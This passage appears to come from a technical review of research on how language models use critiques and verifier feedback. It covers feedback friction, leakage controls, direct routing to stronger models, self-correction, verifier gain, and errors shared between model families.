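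Another approach is to measure leakage without changing the critiques. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had another model check critiques for information that made the problem trivial. They checked feedback to one actor, Gemma 4 26B, on olympiad mathematics and language puzzles, and found leaks in at most 5% of the messages.

That rate is low for a single critique, but their actors had up to ten attempts and so could receive up to nine critiques. If each critique independently had a 5% chance of containing a leak, an actor that received all nine would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one.

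Researchers can also discard the leaking critiques and repeat the analysis. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) does this in a comparison of feedback styles. The style that had produced the most accurate revisions remained the best, but two of its five significant advantages over other styles disappeared.

#### Retries and placebo critiques

Masking and audits don't rule out the possibility that the actor improved because it tried again. Cupiał and colleagues tested this with actors that could see their earlier attempts but received no critique. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, after up to ten attempts. Each episode ended as soon as the actor was right, so the break rate was zero.

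| Test | No critique | Actor's own critique | Critique from the best supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Repeated attempts alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain that actors made with the best supervisor. The remaining 10 to 17 points are better evidence that critiques help, though they are probably somewhat too high because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best supervisor for each actor after seeing the results.

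They also tested whether models that solve more problems on their own make better supervisors. If supervisors mainly passed on their own solutions, ranking them by problems solved should closely match ranking them by how much they help the actor. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.56 for programming and between 0.21 and 0.39 on the other tests. In 29% to 41% of comparisons between two supervisors, the one that scored lower on its own helped the actor more. Being able to solve the problem evidently helps a supervisor, but it doesn't fully explain what makes a critique effective.

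Placebo critiques, which look like feedback but lack the relevant content, provide a stricter test than retries. Kim and colleagues used generic and mismatched critiques in their writing experiment, and neither helped much more than asking for another draft.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) applies the method to small programming models that repair their own failed programs. Its placebos matched the real feedback in layout and number of bullet points, and in another condition the model tried again without feedback. The useful part of the feedback was a concrete result from running the program that showed where it failed. Seeing the failed code again or getting the model's own verbal criticism was not enough. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) adds a placebo made of real error reports from other problems, which controls for the feedback's style as well as its layout.

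A critique that reads "the answer is 42" would improve answers more than any placebo critique, even though it explains nothing. To show that an explanation helped, an experiment therefore needs both a placebo and a mask that hides the answer in the critique. The writing experiment doesn't need the mask, because a story has no single answer for a critique to reveal.

### Sending the question straight to the stronger model

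For a developer who only wants correct answers, leakage isn't a problem in itself. Their practical alternative to supervision is direct routing, which means giving the question to the stronger model and using its answer.

The standard loop is more accurate than direct routing only if the gain exceeds the headroom. With S as the supervisor's accuracy alone and the other symbols as before, the condition is

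A(1 − r) + (1 − A)f > S

If the actor scores 30% and the supervisor 85%, and supervision breaks a tenth of the actor's right answers, it has to fix more than about 83% of the wrong ones to beat direct routing to the supervisor. If the actor scores 80%, fixing more than 65% is enough. The pairs that gain the most from supervision are therefore often the ones where direct routing most easily beats it.

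In all nine of Chen's combinations where the two models were different, the actor's best supervised score was below the score listed for the supervisor alone. The largest gain among them still left gpt-oss-20b 19 points below Gemma 4 on AIME. Some of the listed scores are unreliable, but most of the shortfalls are too large for small errors to reverse.

Zhang and Shrestha found a similar pattern when the stronger model wrote the final answer. For every additional 10 points in the gap between the two models, review scored a further 1.8 points below the stronger model alone. Weak models can still have something to contribute, since on average the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on 7.5% of the questions.

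Review lost most of that potential benefit. Zhang and Shrestha recovered part of it by having both models answer independently and then choosing between the answers. A small classifier that compared features such as the models' confidence and answer length scored 1.2 points above the stronger model alone, and a separate AI judge that read both answers scored 4.1 points above it. Neither method lets one model's mistake influence the other's reasoning, but the classifier must be trained on questions with known answers.

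Direct routing is also impossible when the stronger model lacks information that the weaker model has, as in the geometry system whose supervisor never saw the diagram. Cost is another reason to keep the weaker model, as long as it doesn't need to consult the stronger one too often.

Training on critique-guided revisions can make the gains from supervising a weak model last longer. The writing actor that Kim and colleagues trained this way wrote better first drafts afterwards, without a supervisor.

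## What models do with nearly perfect feedback

Supervisors sometimes misread a problem or object to a right answer. Researchers can prevent most of these failures in an experiment by giving the supervisor the correct answer and a worked solution. The supervisor then knows at least as much about the problem as a stronger model would, so any remaining failure comes mostly from the actor. This shortfall is called feedback friction, and more headroom can't remove it.

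In *Feedback Friction* (June 2025, revised September 2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured how well models use nearly perfect feedback. Even after ten rounds, every answering model scored below what it could have reached by following all the advice it received.

### The experiment

One example is a word problem about a man who has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses 2 more on Wednesday. The actor worked out that 35 were left after Tuesday, but then subtracted 2 from 58 and answered 56. The supervisor pointed out that the 2 should be subtracted from 35, and the actor corrected its answer to 33.

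After each wrong answer, the supervisor reads the correct answer, the worked solution if there is one, and all the earlier attempts and feedback. It then explains the error without revealing the answer, and software masks the answer if it appears in the feedback. On multiplication problems the software also hides the partial products, because otherwise the actor would only have to add them up. The actor then tries again using the full history, up to ten times.

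Correct answers never go back to the actor, so accuracy can't fall and the break rate is zero. The experiment measures how well actors use good advice, but not how well they reject bad advice.

Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

- **A bare verdict** that the answer is wrong.
- **The actor's own explanation** of its error, written with the answer key in view.
- **GPT-4.1 mini's explanation**, written with the same key.

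The actors were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. GPT-4.1 mini's advantage over them came mainly from having the answer key. In informal tests, Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote feedback of about the same quality, so a supervisor's ability may matter little once it has the key.

The nine tests were AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA, TriviaQA, PopQA, MMLU, MMLU Pro and two sets of five-digit multiplication problems, one in base 10 and one in base 16. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, PopQA asks about facts of varying obscurity, and MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro are multiple-choice tests across many academic subjects. These four have no worked solutions, so feedback on them was further from perfect.

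Each test has a target accuracy, which is the score an ideal actor would get by using all the feedback it receives. Jiang and colleagues give no formula for it, but they set the target lower when some of the feedback was faulty. The shortfall therefore depends partly on their judgement of which feedback was good.

### Where the scores stopped

Better feedback helped a lot. The table shows how many more points the Llama models scored with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations than with a bare verdict.

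| Actor | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

On AIME, 26.7 points is 8 problems out of 30. Actors given only a verdict, with no explanation, had just as many attempts, so these differences come from the explanations.

Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. Even the best actors finished 15 to 25 points (roughly five to seven problems) below target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

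The GPQA shortfall is smaller but more surprising. Each question has four options, so an actor that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it knew no science. Yet on multiple-choice questions, actors often kept returning to the same one or two options after the supervisor had rejected them.

No actor got more than 20% of base-16 multiplication problems right after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication. Numbers in base 16 use the letters A to F as extra digits, so 69837 times 5 is 20F913. The supervisor's feedback was also worse in base 16, but the actors missed even the lower target that allowed for this. They probably did badly because each problem takes many steps of unfamiliar arithmetic, and explaining one mistake doesn't prevent others.

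### Ignoring advice and failing to carry it out

Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. The table shows the share that o4-mini attributed to the actor not following good feedback.

| Test | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

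Faulty feedback accounted for most of the rest. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample. Some of these shares come from very few problems, though. For example, six out of seven would give 85.7%.

The paper calls this category feedback resistance, which suggests stubbornness. But o4-mini labeled these cases only as the model "not following the feedback", which can also describe a model that tries to use the advice and fails.

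In one geometry problem, the actor, Llama 4 Scout, had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The supervisor explained that the boundary follows the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners, and that these bisectors are generally slanted. Asked whether it had changed its mind, Scout said yes and described the bisectors correctly. On its second attempt it used them, but wrongly concluded that they enclosed a square and answered 1/4 again. Overall, models claimed to understand the feedback and to have updated their beliefs over 95% of the time. Scout's claim may have been sincere, in that it used the advice but couldn't do the geometry.

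Other failures look more like ignoring the advice. *Dual-Track CoT* (2026), which tests small models in a similar loop, describes an evaluator that correctly identified 23 post-it notes missing from an equation and instructed the solver to account for them. The solver still left them out, although the correction needed no difficult reasoning.

An actor can also be right to resist. In one of the examples of resistance in *Feedback Friction*, Scout had to name the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The supervisor told it to look for the crop that came first, and Scout chose wheat again. The answer key must list another crop, but wheat is at least as good an answer, since Borlaug's work on it in Mexico came before the new rice varieties of the 1960s. Problems with wrong answer keys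 will be over-represented among those left after ten rounds, because good reasoning doesn't lead to the listed answer.

The supervisor could give wrong feedback even when it had the answer key. In a legal question about an unpaid insurance premium, the correct answer depended on the insurer having an independent duty to pay. As supervisor, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly gave feedback that the duty depended on the premiums, which led the actor away from the correct answer.

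### Possible causes

#### Confidence

The June 2025 preprint measured an actor's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its first answer, and found that this didn't predict how much the actor would improve. The published version of *Feedback Friction* used a different measure, semantic entropy, and reports that confident answers resist correction.

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

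H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Low entropy means high confidence. An actor that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of about 0.69.

This is a plausible explanation of friction, but part of the result would appear even without feedback. An actor that gives the same wrong answer 99 times out of 100 will rarely correct it by trying again, but one whose answers vary may soon reach the right one by chance. Comparing actors given an explanation with actors given only a verdict, at each level of confidence, would show whether confident actors make less use of the explanation.

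#### Repeated answers

To make Scout and Maverick vary their answers, Jiang and colleagues first raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly changed.

They then combined this with a filter. The actor wrote 25 answers per round, software removed any that had already proved wrong, and one of the remaining answers became the next attempt. If none remained, the software picked one of the 25 at random. Scores rose on every type of test but stayed below target. If an actor was still wrong after ten rounds on a question with four options, there must have been many rounds in which all 25 answers repeated rejected options or were unreadable.

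#### Familiarity, complexity and difficulty

Other explanations had little support. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to feedback on PopQA questions about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages, which it had presumably seen more often in training. Longer problems didn't increase resistance either. Scout initially got 2.2% of five-digit multiplications and 0.9% of six-digit ones right, and feedback improved the six-digit score more.

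Jiang and colleagues also concluded that the three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model failed on, all three failed on only 2. Of the 163 such questions on MMLU Pro, all three failed on 30.

That is far more overlap than chance would produce. If the models had failed independently at the same overall rates, the expected number of questions that all three failed would be about 0.05 on GPQA and 0.5 on MMLU Pro. Several models evidently fail on some of the same questions, either because the questions are hard or because their answer keys are wrong. Difficulty may therefore still explain part of the friction.

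### Corrections from users

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested shorter and more direct feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult user questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors by reversing cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, swapping one name for another, or reversing a logical condition. Gemini also wrote the sort of brief correction a user might type, such as "You put < instead of >".

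The actors revised each answer with and without the correction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether they had fixed the error. A second test used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table's last column shows the gain divided by the share of errors left unfixed without feedback.

| Errors | Actor | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain | Gain as share of unfixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
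| Inserted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | +9.3 | 68% |
| Inserted | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | +31.6 | 62% |
| Inserted | gpt-oss-20b | 48.5% | 54.7% | +6.2 | 12% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | +19 | 63% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | +27 | 36% |

The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on inserted errors. The figures above come from its tables, where they match the averages of the four error types.

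Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the smaller model benefits far more from feedback. Qwen3-8B gained more points than Gemini, but it also had more errors left to fix and still ended lower. Relative to the errors each model had left to fix, Gemini gained slightly more on the inserted errors and much more on the real complaints. The second comparison is less reliable, because human annotators agreed with the judge on real conversations only slightly more often than chance.

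The result for gpt-oss-20b does not fit a simple pattern by size. Without feedback, the model fixed almost as many errors as Qwen3-8B, but it gained only a fifth as many points from feedback. It was tested on only about 400 answers, but the difference is too large to dismiss as noise.

Qwen3-8B also failed to fix 19% of the inserted errors when the feedback usually contained the correction. Masking can't explain those failures, and neither can the model's commitment to its own reasoning, since another model had written the answers. Qwen3-8B fixed about 66% of the errors when the feedback only pointed to the problem, and about 60% when the feedback only indicated that something was wrong.

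The study also found that model judges can miss the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified 205 cases in which Gemini fixed an inserted error with feedback but not without it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two versions directly, it preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Experiments that ask a model which revision is better may therefore underestimate the value of a critique.

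### Feedback friction in newer models

The models that revised their answers in *Feedback Friction* date from 2024 and early 2025. Lee, Kim and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists. Most models improved little over five rounds when they had to find the faults themselves, but improved a lot when told which checklist items they had missed. This suggests their main difficulty was working out what to fix.

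*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recent models, giving each up to five attempts and feedback after every failure. Friction persisted, but the amount varied widely between models. On one test of specialised knowledge and instructions, five models initially met all the requirements on 0% to 7% of tasks. After feedback based on the grading criteria, they met them on between 27% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 50% (Claude Opus 4.7). These scores aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the supervisors and styles of feedback varied.

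On the same test, Yen and colleagues took the requirements an actor missed at first and measured how many of them it met in its best later attempt.

| What the actor received | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only independent attempts | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique by a supervisor without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a supervisor with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

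A critique written without the criteria was no better than having the model try again. Giving the critic the criteria doubled the repairs, but the models revising their answers still failed to meet about a quarter of the requirements they had first missed.

Claude Opus 5.5 then classified 842 revisions across four tests. It judged that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. In one case, the actor was an adviser on side jobs, instructed to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. It was told that it should have declined, but in four revisions it kept its argument and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added a refusal on its third attempt, and its fourth attempt passed.

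On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program unchanged in 48% of its revisions, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Some revisions addressed all the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened mostly on tasks with many requirements.

Feedback also narrowed the gap between the best and worst actors on one test and widened it on another. On an instruction-following test, the gap was 33.3 points after five independent attempts and 6.7 points after five attempts with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, it grew from 10.8 to 51.7 points. A model that has overlooked an instruction can often follow it once someone points it out, but a model whose program fails a test still has to work out why.

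Across 26 combinations of model and test, a model's gain from extra independent attempts was almost unrelated to its gain from feedback (rank correlation −0.08). Using feedback therefore seems to be partly a separate ability.

#### Training actors to use criticism

Jiang and colleagues suggest training actors to accept feedback, but didn't have the computing power to try it. The results of Singh and colleagues' training experiments are only somewhat encouraging, since most of the improvement came from better first answers rather than better revision.

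Training that rewards a model for accepting critiques, whether or not they are right, could also do harm. In a case from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the actor had correctly answered a geometry problem with 17. The reviewer wrongly objected, and the actor changed its answer to 7. *Feedback Friction* sends back only wrong answers, so its setup would never penalize an actor for accepting every critique.

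*ReCrit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to change their answers only when rechecking justifies it. In one example, a model relied on a general rule of ecology and answered that survival mattered most to a plant population on harsh dunes. When a user asked it to check its reasoning, without giving the answer, the model correctly changed its answer to spreading by clones. *ReCrit* treats giving up a right answer under criticism as a separate failure, called sycophancy.

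An actor trained on critiques may also learn from the answers they contain. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects by training some versions of the actor with only the critique, some with only the correct answer, and some with a generic instruction to check the reasoning and redo it.

### Two limits on the gain

A model may gain little from good feedback either because it is strong and has few errors left to fix, or because it is weak and can't correct the many errors it makes.

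If critique never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the accuracy gain is (1 − A)f, where A is the actor's starting accuracy and f is the share of its wrong answers that it fixes. The gain is small when the actor has few wrong answers to fix or can fix few of them. If the weakest actors can hardly use feedback and f rises with ability, critique should help actors of intermediate ability most. For example, if f were equal to A, the gain would be 9 percentage points for an actor at 10% accuracy, 25 at 50% and 9 at 90%.

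If f were the same for every actor, the weakest would always gain the most. If f rises with the actor's strength, actors of middling strength gain the most only when f starts low enough and rises quickly enough.

Nobody appears to have tested for this peak directly, by giving actors of all abilities the same nearly perfect feedback on the same problems. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. The table combines their ten groups for MMLU Pro into four.

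| How often Llama 3.3 was right in 100 tries | Questions | Accuracy before feedback | Accuracy after feedback | Gain | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% | +61.1 | 67% |
| 10–50% | 161 | 45.3% | 87.6% | +42.2 | 77% |
| 50–90% | 201 | 78.6% | 97.5% | +18.9 | 88% |
| 90–100% | 570 | 97.7% | 100% | +2.3 | 100% |

The model fixes a smaller share of its errors as the questions get harder for it, and its accuracy gains shrink as they get easier. But the gain doesn't peak at medium difficulty, because the model still fixed two thirds of its errors on the questions it found hardest. Multiple choice makes errors easier to fix, since the model can reach the right option by elimination. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, where guessing is useless, accuracy on the hardest group still rose from 5.0% to 73.1%.

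These results compare questions for one fairly capable model, and a much weaker actor might have a far lower fix rate. Even Claude 3.7 could fix fewer than a fifth of its errors in base-16 multiplication, so where the peak lies, if there is one, depends on the task as well as the actor. The weakest actors should gain most from advice that requires only a simple change, but stronger ones should gain more when the advice requires a skill the weakest lack. In the linear-programming experiment by Ren and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 tended to adjust the numbers when the supervisor's criticism called for different constraints.

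## Whether stronger models detect weaker models' errors

In *Feedback Friction*, the supervisor had the answer key, so it knew which answers were wrong. Supervisors normally have no key and must find the errors themselves, which they may fail to do even on problems they can solve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could each solve nearly all of a set of easy maths problems, yet differed by about 10 points in how accurately they judged other models' solutions. A supervisor that solved each of these problems afresh and compared answers would hardly ever be wrong, so the models must sometimes have followed the solution they were judging instead.

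### Self-correction since 2023

The best-known evidence that models miss errors is about their own errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked four models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 had 8 fewer right answers after one round than at first, and 13 fewer after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two rounds.

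Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% under this method, but fell from 75.9% to 74.7% when the model revised without it. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

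Newer models do better, at least on answers that are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five of them on several tasks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). One task was SAT, where the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Another was a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where checking an answer takes expert knowledge. The fix and break rates below are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

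| Model | SAT score | Fix rate | Break rate | Humanity's Last Exam score | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
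| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0 → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models found many of their errors and kept almost all their right answers. On the exam, four of the five changed more than half of their right answers. Their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to begin with. Scores that low on multiple-choice questions also suggest that many of the right answers were lucky guesses, which the models could easily get wrong on a second guess.

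Stav and colleagues compared self-correction with a single answer, not with majority voting, so extra attempts may account for some of the gains. Huang and colleagues had asked for comparisons with majority voting after finding that a vote among nine answers scored 88.2%, while a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%.

Many models now also check their work while writing the first answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that even models without special training in long reasoning often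 corrected them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions also became better at judging other models' solutions.

### Verifier gain

A verifier is a supervisor that only accepts or rejects answers. Lu and colleagues measured how much one could help if the actor kept answering until the verifier accepted. With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. They therefore define verifier gain as

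verifier gain = precision − actor's accuracy alone

Let A be the actor's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true-positive rate) and u the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Then

precision = A·t / (A·t + (1 − A)·u)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the actor is right 40% of the time, then out of every 100 answers the verifier accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 48 accepted answers, 75% are right.

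| Actor alone | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 33.3% | +23.3 |
| 40% | 36 | 12 | 75.0% | +35.0 |
| 70% | 63 | 6 | 91.3% | +21.3 |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 97.6% | +7.6 |

With these rates, the gain is largest for an actor that scores about 32%. Unlike a critique loop, this procedure can't lower a strong actor's score as long as t is larger than u. A false alarm only leads to another attempt, whereas in a critique loop, or when a supervisor interrupts a running agent, it can spoil correct work.

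The formula gives a best case because it assumes that all problems are equally hard for the actor. In practice, the actor never solves some problems, and retries can't help with those. Lu and colleagues checked the formula on 144 pairings of smaller models. The calculated gain tracked the actual gain across pairings, more closely with ten attempts than with three. The formula is therefore useful for ranking verifiers, though not for predicting a score.

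### Weak models make more obvious mistakes

The formula also wrongly assumes that the verifier judges every actor equally well. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare actors fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every actor had got wrong at least once.

As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which may have lowered the second figure, but nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the models producing them grew stronger. This decline persisted when the verifiers were reasoning models.

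Weak models' wrong answers more often contained contradictions or basic arithmetic mistakes, or stopped without a final answer. Strong models tended to make one mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from there. Someone who checks whether each step follows from the last will more easily catch the mistakes typical of weak models.

Missed errors are a second cause of the actor-ceiling effect, besides the break-even arithmetic. If a supervisor flags only 17% of an actor's wrong answers, and the actor revises only flagged answers, it can fix at most 17% of its errors. An actor with 80% accuracy could then gain at most 3.4 points, and it would lose that whole gain if it changed more than about one in 24 of its right answers to wrong ones.

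Filtering answers through a verifier can also bring a weaker model's results close to a stronger model's. On a set of moderately easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. When the answering model was strong, GPT-4o was little more useful as a verifier than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither added more than about 10 points.

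Problem difficulty mostly affected how often verifiers rejected right answers. Verifiers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong, so they rejected more right answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained this kind of error. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers ordinary models caught, but the two reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested caught more on easier problems.

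### Models from the same family

Lu and colleagues tested whether it matters which model wrote the answer being verified. They used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Verifiers judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (Llama 3 is one family), and answers from other families. The researchers counted base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, as separate families.

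Larger models and better problem-solvers usually judged answers more accurately overall. But the better a model was at solving problems, the more wrong answers it accepted from itself and other models in its family, while it accepted slightly fewer from other families. Larger verifiers rejected fewer right answers but did not reliably catch more wrong ones. Verifier gain was highest when a model judged answers from a different family, lower when it judged another model in its own family, and lowest when it judged itself.

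Reasoning training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by an average of 8.2 points and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points. It also widened the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification, as both families gained less from judging their own answers and became more useful as verifiers for other families.

Some of this pattern would appear even if models had no bias towards models from their own family. A strong model that judges its own answers has few wrong ones to reject, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder for almost any verifier to catch. When the same model judges other families, many of the models it judges are weaker. Lu and colleagues did find that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the verifiers' own, but models with similar solutions may also be similar in strength.

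*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations better, though it only covers questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. The analysis then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how hard each error was for all verifiers to detect. After both adjustments, the models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

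#### How shared errors get through

Related models can make the same mistake independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

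Suppose a supervisor checks an actor's answers by solving the problems itself and approving the answers that match its own. If it fails 30% of the problems the actor got wrong, and gives the actor's wrong answer on 60% of those, it approves 18% of the actor's errors. If it gave the same wrong answer on only a third of those, it would approve 10%. A more accurate supervisor fails fewer problems, but one closely related to the actor is likely to match the actor's wrong answer more often when it does fail. A larger model from the actor's family may therefore be much more accurate than the actor and still approve the mistakes they share.

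Choosing a model from a different family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The best models may share fewer errors when judging detailed requirements. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistaken verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

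Agreement between families can therefore still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing answers by agreement among models from other families worked better on all seven tests than asking the actor to judge its own candidates. However, these studies concern verdicts, and good verdicts don't ensure good revisions. For example, one of Chen's cross-family pairs, GLM-5.1 and Nemotron, lost accuracy on every test.

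Lu and colleagues also found larger verifier gains in mathematics, Sudoku and a version of SAT than on factual and scientific questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce. Checking a fact usually requires knowing it, so a verifier has little advantage if it knows only what the model that answered knows. Verifiers also had little advantage in matrix multiplication, because the usual way to check the product is to repeat the calculation.

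### How far solving ability predicts detection

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the models that solved more problems were also better at judging answers, on average across all problems. They measured judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so random verdicts score 50%.

The relation was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where each improvement in solving brought a similar improvement in judging. It almost disappeared on hard maths problems. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged solutions with about 70% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neither model was good enough at these problems for Qwen3-32B's advantage in solving to improve its judging.

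Written proofs are a harder test because comparing final answers isn't enough. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) had six models judge olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-35B, 76.6%, a modest gap for models so different in scale. The smaller models rejected good proofs about as often as the larger ones did, but accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed ones.

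In one case, gpt-oss-120b missed an error by repeating an invalid step from the proof and approving it. In another, it noticed that a justification was missing, supplied one itself and accepted the proof. The second failure comes from mathematical ability, because a supervisor that can fill a gap may overlook the actor's omission.

The verifier's prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt that required strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because the model began rejecting correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. With 12 specialised prompts, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt.

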